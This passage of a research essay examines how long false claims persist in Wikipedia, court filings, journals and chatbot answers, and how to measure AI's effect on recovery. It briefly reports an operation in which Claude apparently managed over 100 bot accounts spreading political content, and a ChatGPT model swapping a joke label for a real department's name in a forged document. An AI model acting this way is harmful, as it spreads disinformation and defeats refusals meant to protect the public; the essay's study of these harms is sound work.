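Average lifetime = number of errors present ÷ number entering per day

Here it is 109 ÷ 10, or 10.9 days. Researchers could estimate the first number by auditing existing articles and the second by auditing a random sample of new edits as they arrive. The formula doesn't work while the number of errors is still growing quickly, as the number of invented references in journals has been. In that case, researchers would need to repeat the audits and model the growth.

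Checking every sentence by hand is expensive. Detectors can reduce the work, provided researchers correct for their mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combines random sampling of web pages with estimates of how often six detectors are wrong, and treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement instead of a label. In its simplest form, the correction is:

True share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

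If a detector flags 6% of articles, wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones and catches 80% of AI-written ones, the estimated share of AI-written articles is (0.06 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or 6.3%. People still have to check the sources to find out how much of the AI-written text is false.

The detection rate is often the hardest part to establish. Wiki Education acknowledges in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that it has no good way to assess how much AI-written text Pangram misses. Its earlier audit could have provided some evidence about missed errors if staff had checked a random sample of the 2,900 articles that Pangram had not flagged. If they had checked 100 and all had passed, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the unflagged articles would fail. That would still allow for up to about 87 bad articles, nearly half the number that Pangram flagged (178).

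Court filings would be easier to audit. A researcher could draw filings at random, including ones the other side did not challenge, and use software to look up each cited case. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the non-profit Free Law Project. Journal references could be checked in a similar way, but people would still have to review those the software failed to match, since only 30 of the 464 suspicious references were confirmed as fabrications. Neither check would find a real source cited for something it does not contain, which was by far the more common fault in Wiki Education's audit.

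## False claims that persist in AI systems' answers

A chatbot can keep repeating a falsehood after editors have removed it from the original document. The claim may still be in the model's training data, on a web page the system finds while answering, or in AI-written text that other systems use as a source. Each case requires a different correction.

| Route | What a correction must change | How soon it can take effect |
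|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data, and then the model, which the developer has to retrain or replace | When the developer next releases a model, often months later |
| Live web search | The pages that the search returns, or their ranking | Once the search engine has indexed the correction, possibly within hours or days |
| AI-written sources | Every copy still in use, or the way systems choose their sources | No fixed limit, because new copies can replace those that editors remove |

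Retraining helps only if the model learns from the new data that the claim is false, and a warning label may not be enough. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes "negation neglect", in which models absorbed false statements from training text despite its repeated warnings that they were false. Fact-checking articles may work better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that political persuasion researcher Morgan Wack and others found that having such articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about the claims they cover. This may be because a fact-check usually gives the true account as well as denying the false one.

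Live search can deliver a correction much sooner if the system finds it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find a relevant page and 32.7% from using a related page with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots also did better when researchers supplied the evidence.

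Where and in what language someone publishes a correction affects whether chatbots use it. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 did so in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The chatbots correctly answered 79.3% of questions from the BBC's Hindi service, compared with about 90% for the other five services, and they often made errors because they had used an English page instead. A correction that appears only in Hindi, or only on a site that blocks AI crawlers, could be missing from many answers.

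Blocking a bad source doesn't always remove its claims. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in March 2025. The Decoder reports that Copilot then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

### Official corrections and retracted papers

Official corrections are useful for studying training data because they are dated and specify what was wrong. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched public datasets for errors that the European Union had later corrected in its laws. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of the 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) still had their original wording. For example, the French text of one directive required companies to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two.

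Gracia then wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction, and put them to five models without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 matched neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version of the law. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) gave the uncorrected version. All five models gave the uncorrected version's answer on whether a safety test for plastic food packaging was mandatory. A user who checked that answer against the law as first published would find the same error, because the EU leaves the original online and publishes the correction separately.

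The models did little better when they were given both versions side by side, choosing the corrected one 53.4% of the time. But when each version was dated and the correction was labeled, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. This shows that a label works in a prompt, where the model can use it while answering. Gracia did not test whether the same label would work as well in training data, and negation neglect is a reason to doubt that it would.

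Gracia also did not show that these datasets caused the wrong answers. A model trained on the legal dataset favoured the uncorrected wording no more often than the model it was built from did. An AI model did almost all the classification, and a law student checked only some of the examples.

Retracted papers reach training data too. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. This information is easy to obtain, since the public database OpenAlex flagged all but five papers in a separate sample of 397 retracted papers.

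Chatbots don't reliably flag retractions either, according to two earlier studies that Gracia cites. A thorough test would name some retracted papers and also ask questions whose usual answers depend on such papers, since most people asking for health advice never mention a paper. It would also include sound papers, because otherwise a chatbot that called every paper retracted would get a perfect score. Repeating a retracted paper's finding isn't always an error. Among the papers Gracia matched, the retraction notices cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and neither makes a result false.

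### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to find out whether chatbots would repeat it. She and her team described it in blog posts and in two fake preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), credited to the made-up researchers Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, claimed that the condition affected roughly one person in 90,000.

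| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A blog post on Medium uses the name |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT present the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a paper that cites the disease |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
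| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Nature's reporting, gives the date of the chatbots' answers. If that date is right, the disease appeared in chatbots' answers at most about six weeks after the first blog post, or within four days of the first preprint if that was the source. Retraining would probably have taken longer, so the chatbots more likely found the disease through live search, although Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data shape answers.

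Correction took far longer. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), stayed online for 704 days. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which cited the made-up disease, stood for 16 months. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal had made chatbots treat the disease as better established. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after Nature's article, but nobody can say how long that took without dated tests of the same questions.

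The starting date for a correction is also unclear, because anyone who read the fake papers could tell they were fake. At least one stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Readers of the preprint had the correction from the first day, but chatbot users usually saw only the claim.

### Asking the same questions over time

Researchers can measure persistence in AI answers by putting fixed questions to the same systems on a series of dates. For each claim and date t, they record:

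- a(t) = the share of answers that affirm the claim
- m(t) = the share that mention the complete claim without affirming or rejecting it
- r(t) = the share that mention it and reject it
- o(t) = the share that leave it out, or give no answer

The four shares add up to 1. The sum a(t) + m(t) is the share of answers in which a reader sees the claim without being told it is false. Plotting this sum over time gives a recovery curve.

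Some answers are hard to classify. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The answer did not mention a lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph. NPR classed such mixed answers as "muddled" and counted them as failures. Another researcher could reasonably count an answer with a late caveat as mentioning the claim without affirming it, so a study needs to decide how to classify such answers before collecting them.

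Missing answers also need a separate count. After NPR sent Microsoft a list of searches that had produced misleading AI summaries, those searches stopped producing summaries. This removed the false claims but did not replace them with correct ones.

Slightly rewording a question so that it assumes something false can make models much less accurate. Stanford HAI describes a version of the news test in which researchers altered one detail of each question in this way. The accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% and 70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the false assumption in 80% of the altered questions but answered only 55% correctly. Researchers should keep each wording fixed and report neutral and leading questions separately, because a change in the mix of questions could otherwise look like recovery.

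Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot affirms a false claim in 20% of its answers, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the error, and it takes 14 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of the rate. If five of the 20 answers affirm the claim, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%.

Companies can change a model or its search system without announcing it, which makes a sudden improvement hard to interpret. Researchers can detect many such changes by asking unrelated control questions on the same dates. If those answers shift too, the improvement probably came from an update rather than the correction of one claim. Researchers can also ask every question with web search switched off, where the product allows it, to see whether the model itself has changed.

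### AI-written articles that become sources

An AI-written article can keep a false claim in circulation without endorsing it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested this with simulated communities of AI writers, using twelve facts that were each paired with a false version. For example, NASA held a 2015 briefing about Mars in Washington; in the false version, it was in Houston. Four models wrote about each fact separately. In each of five rounds, two writers produced one short article each.

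Each AI writer worked from twelve items: six gave the false version, two gave the true one, two provided background, and the last two depended on the condition. After two shared rounds, Liu split each community into two branches. In the recirculation branch, the last two items were articles the AI writers had produced in the previous round. In the other branch, they were outside accounts, three quarters of them false, padded to the same length. The writers were told to write for a general audience using the material supplied, but were not told to check facts.

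Liu recorded whether each article contained the complete false claim, whether it endorsed the claim and whether it explicitly rejected it. The table gives the results for the last round, with 96 articles in each branch.

| Articles that… | Outside accounts | Recirculated articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
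| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |
| Reject it | 15 | 18 | +3.12 (−3.12 to 10.42) |
| Adopt the true account | 25 | 22 | −3.12 (−9.38 to 3.12) |

A score based only on endorsement would show an improvement of more than a third, from 22 articles to 14. But the complete claim appeared in more articles, because writers had turned assertions into reports of what other people said. In one branch 48 articles repeated the falsehood without endorsing or rejecting it, and in the other 60 did. Even a cautious sentence such as "most community posts place the event in Houston" gives the next writer enough information to repeat the error.

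Only the increase in complete claims is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it came almost entirely from one model. With recirculation, the number of Kimi's articles containing the claim rose from 17 to 23 out of 24, while the total for the other three models rose from 68 to 69. A second AI annotator found a slight fall for those three, from 65 to 63. The published interval accounts for variation between facts but not between models, so it makes the result look more certain for AI writers in general than it is.

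Liu also tested whether removing the false detail from earlier articles would stop later ones from repeating it. For example, one edit replaced "place the event in Houston" with "place it in one location" and left the rest of the article unchanged. The edits made almost no difference. In the first trial, 35 of 48 new articles contained the unrejected claim when the writers had seen the original text, and 36 of 48 did when they had seen the edited text. In the second trial, the count was 36 in both cases.

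This is probably because the writers could still find Houston in the six false accounts that arrived every round. Liu also left many of the earlier articles unedited, changing only those that mentioned the claim without taking a position. Removing the detail did help with a false quotation, one of the extra cases used to develop the method. One model repeated the quotation in both of its articles before the edit and in neither afterwards, and Liu got the same result when rerunning the test.

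The simulation is a poor guide to what happens after a successful correction, because false accounts outnumbered true ones by three to one throughout. In the comparison branch, 89% of final articles already contained the complete claim, so recirculation could not raise the share much. Returning articles may also have slightly increased the supply of false claims, since most of them probably contained the claim, while a quarter of the outside accounts gave only the truth. A researcher could study recovery by running the same experiment with a growing share of true accounts and counting the rounds until the claim disappears.

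### Repeated audits of chatbots

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

The two changes together make the trend look less alarming. Assuming every answer repeated the claim, debunked it or declined to respond, the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones because they had largely stopped refusing to answer.

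Results also vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20%, one month before the 35%. With ten claims per audit, a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of a little over 28% for January 2026, but given the earlier swings, the drop from 35% is weak evidence of improvement. NewsGuard's public summary of its May 2026 audit gives no overall rate.

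The prompts are the main point of dispute. NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt that imitates someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). If chatbots repeated false claims in response to 15% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malicious ones, the audit would report 35%. That average would greatly overstate the risk to people asking honest questions. It would still be informative about the use of chatbots to write propaganda, but that is a different risk and needs its own figure.

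In a joint test in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They left out malicious prompts. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Google, whose products did well, still objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

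NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, which most audits do not do. The chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often than that first page. Search results are a rough baseline because many people who do not ask a chatbot would use a search engine instead.

An audit can also cover errors that nobody planted. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is close to NewsGuard's August 2025 figure, but Forum AI counted any factual error, including errors unrelated to a circulating falsehood.

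These audits test how chatbots handle claims current at the time, so they don't measure recovery. The rate could stay at 30% whether chatbots stop repeating each claim within a day or keep repeating it for years. To measure recovery, NewsGuard would need to keep asking about the old claims in later audits.

### From public correction to corrected answers

Nobody appears to have measured how long chatbots take to give correct answers after a public correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has come closest. From February 2026 its reporters asked several models a neutral question just before publishing each fact-check, and asked again afterwards. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 of them from before publication and six from after.

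Some models used the fact-checks. Grok and one Gemini model first accepted false claims about an image of burning ambulances and a confrontation in Parliament, but later rejected them, citing Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

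Full Fact describes some corrections as coming "days later" but gives no exact delays. Chance could also account for some of the improvement. If a chatbot is wrong about a claim half the time, half of its initial errors will be followed by a correct answer the next time anyone asks, even if nothing has changed. An answer that cites the new fact-check is better evidence that the correction worked.

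The companies objected that Full Fact had tested the models through interfaces for software developers, which can behave differently from the consumer products. Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims in its own tests. Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, so they do not show when the website began giving correct answers.

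A study of the delay could combine Full Fact's before-and-after questions with the survival analysis that Shi and colleagues used for Wikipedia:

1. Fact-checkers share 40 false claims before publishing their verdicts. The researchers keep all 40 in the study, including those that chatbots initially get right, and add some true claims to catch chatbots that reject everything.
2. The researchers put a neutral and a leading question about each claim to six consumer products, ten times each, in a new session every time.
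3. They do this just before the correction appears, and again after six hours, one day, three days, one week, two weeks, one month and three months.
4. Software sorts the answers into the four categories above, and people check a random sample.
5. A product counts as corrected on the first date when no more than two of its 20 answers about a claim leave it unrejected, provided the next date gives the same result.
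6. Products that never reach that point count as censored cases in a Kaplan–Meier estimate.

For the 40 false claims, this would produce 38,400 answers. An answer that omits the claim would count as failing to reject it only if the answer accepted the question's false assumption. The researchers would start timing when the correction was published or when the first false answer appeared, whichever came later, because some chatbots may pick up a claim only after someone has corrected it. Shi and colleagues used a similar starting rule. They checked their software's dates by hand and found that it had identified the right revision for 87% of the warnings added to articles and 94% of the removed citations.

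The gap between test dates limits how precisely a study can measure the delay. If a product is wrong on day three and right on day seven, the study should report a delay of three to seven days. The questions would also have to stay secret until the study ends, because companies can fix the particular answers that researchers show them. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its responses.

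Asking the same questions with web search switched off would show how complete the recovery is. A product might answer correctly within two days with search on but still affirm the false claim three months later with search off. The old answer could then return whenever the search failed to find the right page.

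## Telling AI's effect on recovery from other causes

Suppose corrections to false posts on a platform take 15 hours to appear one year and 20 the next, while AI-generated fakes become more common. AI may have caused the slowdown, but the platform may also have changed its rules or lost fact-checkers, people may have grown more distrustful, or the year's news may have been harder to check.

Some causes other than AI are easy to overlook. X's scoring code never displays a Community Note that confirms a post is true. *Fact-check? True!* (2026), a study of posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to check, found 2,981 such notes on 1,557 posts, none of them visible to the public. A genuine photograph that people wrongly call fake therefore cannot get a visible confirming note, with or without AI. Corrections could also slow down if a small group of volunteers lost interest, since the top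 1% of contributors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

Governments can also remove evidence needed to correct a falsehood. The Brennan Center for Justice tested chatbots on election conspiracy theories. Lawrence Norden of the center said that many of the broken links in the chatbots' answers led to federal pages the Trump administration had taken down (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

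### Recovery with and without the AI system

Let T₁ be the recovery time with an AI system deployed, and T₀ the recovery time over the same period if nobody had deployed it. The system's effect is T₁ − T₀. Researchers can observe only one of the two, so they must estimate the other from a comparable case, such as an earlier year or another country. T₀ is different from the baseline on a recovery curve, which is the level of error without the false claim.

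Some false claims would never have existed without AI, so they have no T₀. Comparing accumulated error across the whole record solves this problem, because a claim that never appeared adds nothing to the total.

Few studies have attempted either comparison. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed 86 publications from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off laboratory experiments. Some tested whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work, and others tested whether AI-generated content affected people's memory. Such experiments can measure how an item affects the person who sees it, but recovery also depends on fact-checkers, platforms and how often the claim returns.

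Lai and colleagues used a workshop with 16 participants to develop four questions that any study of AI's effects should answer, and all four apply to recovery time.

Detectors of AI-generated content get worse as generators improve, which can create false trends. *The Synthetic Media Shift* tested the detector RINE on images from X. RINE caught 75% of AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while its false-positive rate stayed near 31%. If 20% of images were AI-generated throughout, RINE would flag 39% of all images at the start and 32% at the end, so AI use would appear to decline even though it hadn't changed. A study that compares whole records with and without access to a product avoids this problem, because it requires only data on where and when people could use the product.

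The baseline is recovery time before the AI system arrived, and Community Notes has hardly any data from that period. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and X extended notes worldwide the following month. During most of the earlier trial, fewer than 1,000 people a month wrote notes. Wikipedia is a better source for a baseline because its edit history goes back much further.

AI's effect is easier to separate from other causes in a fairly controlled system, such as a court, than in a sprawling one, such as social media. Courts keep dated records and could require lawyers to declare how they used AI. Researchers could then compare how long invented citations and other citation errors remain uncorrected. On social media, claims move between platforms, and no single organisation holds all the data.

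Lai and colleagues give evacuations as an example of an outcome with several possible causes. People have stayed behind in past disasters because they never received the order or could not afford to leave, so a low evacuation rate is weak evidence that an AI fake misled residents. A study of recovery time should record rule changes, the number of active fact-checkers and the volume of news, because these can also affect it.

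### AI-generated posts compared with other false posts

The easiest comparison is between AI-generated falsehoods and other falsehoods on the same platform. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, all with a Community Note that contributors had rated helpful. They used a language model to classify the posts from the text of the notes, and classed 6,024 (7.3%) as AI-generated.

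| | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Rated low in believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Average followers of the account | 596,041 | 881,884 |

The AI-generated posts also spread further. Drolsbach and colleagues estimated that these posts received 16% more reposts and 12% more views, after adjusting for differences in topic, media type, account size and other features. The believability ratings came from the same language model, although human coders largely agreed with its ratings when comparing pairs of posts.

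*The Synthetic Media Shift* measured only part of the recovery time, the wait for a first note. The median wait was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for real videos with misleading captions. But 36% of posts with AI-generated videos had a note that reached a verdict, compared with 30% of posts with miscaptioned ones. The abstract describes this as reaching consensus "more quickly", but the paper reports how often posts reached a verdict and how many notes that took, not how many hours.

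Attributing these differences to AI requires assuming that the two groups would otherwise have recovered equally fast and that the sample represents each group fairly. The second assumption is doubtful because the data include only posts that users flagged. Suppose half of 1,000 AI fakes are crude and half are convincing, and contributors correct 40% of the crude ones and 5% of the convincing ones. The sample will contain 200 crude fakes and 25 convincing ones. AI fakes will then look mostly crude and easy to correct, because most of the convincing ones are missing from the sample.

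The same bias could exaggerate how widely AI fakes spread. If obscure AI fakes are harder to notice than other obscure falsehoods, fewer of them will enter the sample, and the average AI fake in it will be more popular. Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge that some AI-generated posts probably went undetected. They also kept only posts with a helpful note, so one cannot tell from their data how many false posts went uncorrected. If a note debunked an AI image without mentioning AI, the post could be placed in the comparison group.

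AI fakes can slow the correction of other posts, so comparing AI-made posts with the rest would miss some of AI's effect even with a perfect sample. Suppose contributors can check 100 posts a day and receive 80. If AI adds 40 more a day, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After ten days, 200 posts are waiting, and a new post waits two days whether or not AI made it. The comparison would show no difference in waiting time between the two groups, although AI caused the entire delay.

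AI can also make people suspicious of real content. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users judge whether media are genuine. Over a year, the forum's bias towards calling real content AI-generated grew stronger, while its overall accuracy held steady. A study of only AI-generated items would miss this harm.

### Before and after a product launch

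Comparing recovery before and after a launch includes these indirect effects, but it assumes that nothing else affecting recovery changed at the same time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that notes about AI-generated videos surged after the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 launched, so those launches are a natural place to look for changes in recovery time.

However, the correction system was also changing. The number of monthly note writers roughly doubled, from just over 20,000 at the end of 2023 to about 40,000 in the second half of 2024. AI note writers followed in 2025, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that in February 2026 X introduced notes that Grok drafts and contributors help revise. The median delay for displayed notes held fairly steady up to May 2025, but this doesn't rule out an effect from AI fakes, because more contributors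 could have offset a larger workload.

Researchers can remove some of these influences by comparing two groups over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences:

Effect = (after − before in the exposed group) − (after − before in the less exposed group)

If the median correction time rises from 15 to 21 hours in the exposed group and from 15 to 19 hours in the comparison group, the estimated effect is two hours, the difference between the two increases. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the product.

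*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) used this design to compare courses where students could easily substitute AI for their own work with courses where this was harder, before and after ChatGPT's release. A study of recovery could compare claims that depend on a supposed recording with claims that misuse a real statistic. But if the same fact-checkers handle both kinds of claim, AI fakes will delay corrections to both, and the method will underestimate the effect.

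### Places with and without the product

Companies often launch products in some countries first, which gives researchers a comparison group. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect. It found that the tool changed the petitions people wrote but not how the petitions fared. Similarly, evidence that AI has increased the number of false articles doesn't show that recovery has slowed.

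The study compared people by whether they had access to the tool rather than whether they used it, so differences between enthusiastic users and everyone else are not mistaken for the tool's effect.

False claims are harder to study this way because they cross borders. A video generator available only in the United States can produce a fake that Australians see the same day, so researchers can no longer use Australia to see what recovery would look like without the product. Comparing languages instead of countries reduces this problem, since a claim in Finnish spreads less easily among Japanese speakers. But languages differ in how many fact-checkers they have and how well chatbots work in them. Researchers would have to assume that these differences stayed constant, or measure them.

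### Randomised access

Randomly assigning access to AI removes the systematic differences between people who choose to use it and people who do not. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), researchers gave different groups of social media users different AI tools. None of the four tools detectably changed how strongly people agreed that AI can make discussions less polarizing. The same design could measure recovery if researchers planted harmless invented claims and tracked them.

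An AI fact-checking tool given to half of a forum's users would also help the other half, because people in different groups see each other's posts, as they did in X's own experiment with notes. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the tool to some whole forums and not others, but they then need many forums. Giving people a new fact-checking tool is also easier to justify than giving them a new way to make convincing fakes, so experiments may reveal more about AI's benefits than its harms.

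### Are fears about AI misinformation overblown?

Without good comparisons, much of the debate is about what effects to expect from AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the predicted large effects had not happened. Their case rests on premises about demand, quality and personalisation.

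Simon and colleagues argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, but most people saw few of them and a small group sought them out, so most additional false stories would go unread.

Some evidence suggests that simple methods that don't require AI still meet much of the demand for misleading content. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, 60% of the image posts from X were real images with misleading captions, while 16% were AI-generated images. In July 2024, Axios' *The AI-generated disinformation dystopia that wasn't* observed that most viral falsehoods during breaking news used false context, not doctored media.

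But AI-generated posts get more reposts, which could mean that people see more falsehoods overall, or that AI fakes take attention from other falsehoods. *Generative propaganda* (2025) found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more disinformation, on a wider range of subjects, after adopting AI. Repetition may matter too, because people tend to find repeated claims truer. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) considers how AI could reword one message for many accounts. Simon and Altay doubt that repetition has a strong effect outside experiments, partly because the effect disappears when people distrust the source.

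The demand argument is much weaker for documents and AI answers. An invented court ruling can enter a filing without anyone wanting it, and chatbots repeated the invented disease bixonimania from obscure papers that few people had read. Simon and colleagues set such accidental errors aside because they saw no clear way for well-intentioned users to spread them and create a significant risk, but court filings and scientific journals have since proved to be two such ways.

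The sceptics also argue that better fakes need not be more persuasive, because Photoshop already let people make convincing images and supporters of a cause will accept crude ones. Reliable news is so much more common than misinformation that, by their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh it. In 2025 Simon and Altay accepted that cheaper high-quality production probably helps producers of misinformation more than news organisations, which have reputations to protect. They still did not expect it to change many votes.

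Experiments with early models mostly support the narrower claim that AI text is about as persuasive as human text. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), 24.4% of people who read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-3's version therefore raised agreement by about 83% as much as the original did. The Russia-linked site also published more after it adopted AI, and its articles stayed about as persuasive.

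A fake can delay recovery without being more persuasive. If two fake images are equally persuasive but one takes three days longer to expose, that one will cause more false belief. Corrections can still reduce the influence of AI text. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a misleading AI-written article influenced readers regardless of whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Debunking reduced this influence, but only debunking combined with an advance warning about AI sources eliminated it.

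The third premise is that personalising messages adds little, because reaching people costs more than writing the messages and targeted political advertising has small effects. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* similarly says that generative AI lowers bad actors' costs but gives them no new capabilities.

AI can now also do some of the distribution. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* describes an operation in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, managed more than 100 bot accounts that spread political content to real users. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people they persuaded. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, but point out that researchers paid people to take part. That objection is weaker now that many people consult chatbots by choice. Norden told Hendrix that about half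 of Americans use them, and a quarter do so daily.

The sceptics have a strong case that AI has not transformed elections in wealthy democracies, where most of their evidence comes from, but that evidence is less useful for judging how quickly a record recovers. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could matter more where little other information is available, and little is often available in the first hours after an attack or disaster. The effects could also grow as AI tools improve. R Street's *AI and Elections* judged past effects much smaller than feared but warned that 2026 could be different.

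### When harms and benefits cancel out

AI also speeds up checking. In *Fact-check? True!*, Grok answered users' questions about posts after a median of 59 seconds. When a Community Note appeared on the same post, it came a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Of the 29,294 posts, 84.4% had no note, not even a hidden one. Like other replies, Grok's answers are closer to a first challenge than to a visible correction, but they reach many posts that volunteers never write notes on.

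Chatbots also reject many false claims about elections. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model it tested affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. In the Brennan Center's tests, every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. But half the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and AI tools also produced convincing fake evidence for the same theories. One ChatGPT model refused to forge a federal document but offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". A second ChatGPT model then removed the joke and put in the real department's name.

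A single net figure can hide effects like these. Suppose researchers could measure the average correction time with and without AI generators, and with and without AI checking tools:

| | No AI checking tools | AI checking tools |
|---|---|---|
| No AI generators | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| AI generators | 32 hours | 20 hours |

If the generators and the checking tools arrive together, the average correction time is 20 hours both before and after, so a before-and-after study would find no effect. The generators still add 12 hours without the tools and 8 hours with them. With the tools in place, making the generators' output easier to identify could bring the average back down towards 12 hours, but someone who saw only the net change of zero would have no reason to try this.

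The balance can also shift quickly. If generators improve while checking tools stay the same, the average recovery time will rise, even though earlier studies found no effect. The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. For example, faster checks of written claims in English don't help someone waiting for a verdict on a faked recording in Hindi.

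## Which measures could evaluate deployed AI across a society

A societal-level evaluation repeatedly measures an AI system's effect on a whole population or public record, an effect that can't be measured by testing the model alone. Most measures of recovery come from one-off studies, and a method that works once in a laboratory may not work as a regular public statistic.

### Criteria for a usable measure

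A measure needs seven properties to serve as a regular evaluation:

- Clear definition: two teams working from the same data would get the same number.
- Representative sample: the cases resemble the whole population of claims, documents or people, including errors that nobody has noticed.
- Repeatability: researchers can take the same measurement again next quarter.
- Baseline: there is an earlier reading or an unaffected group for comparison.
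- Sensitivity: the number moves when a company releases or changes an important AI product.
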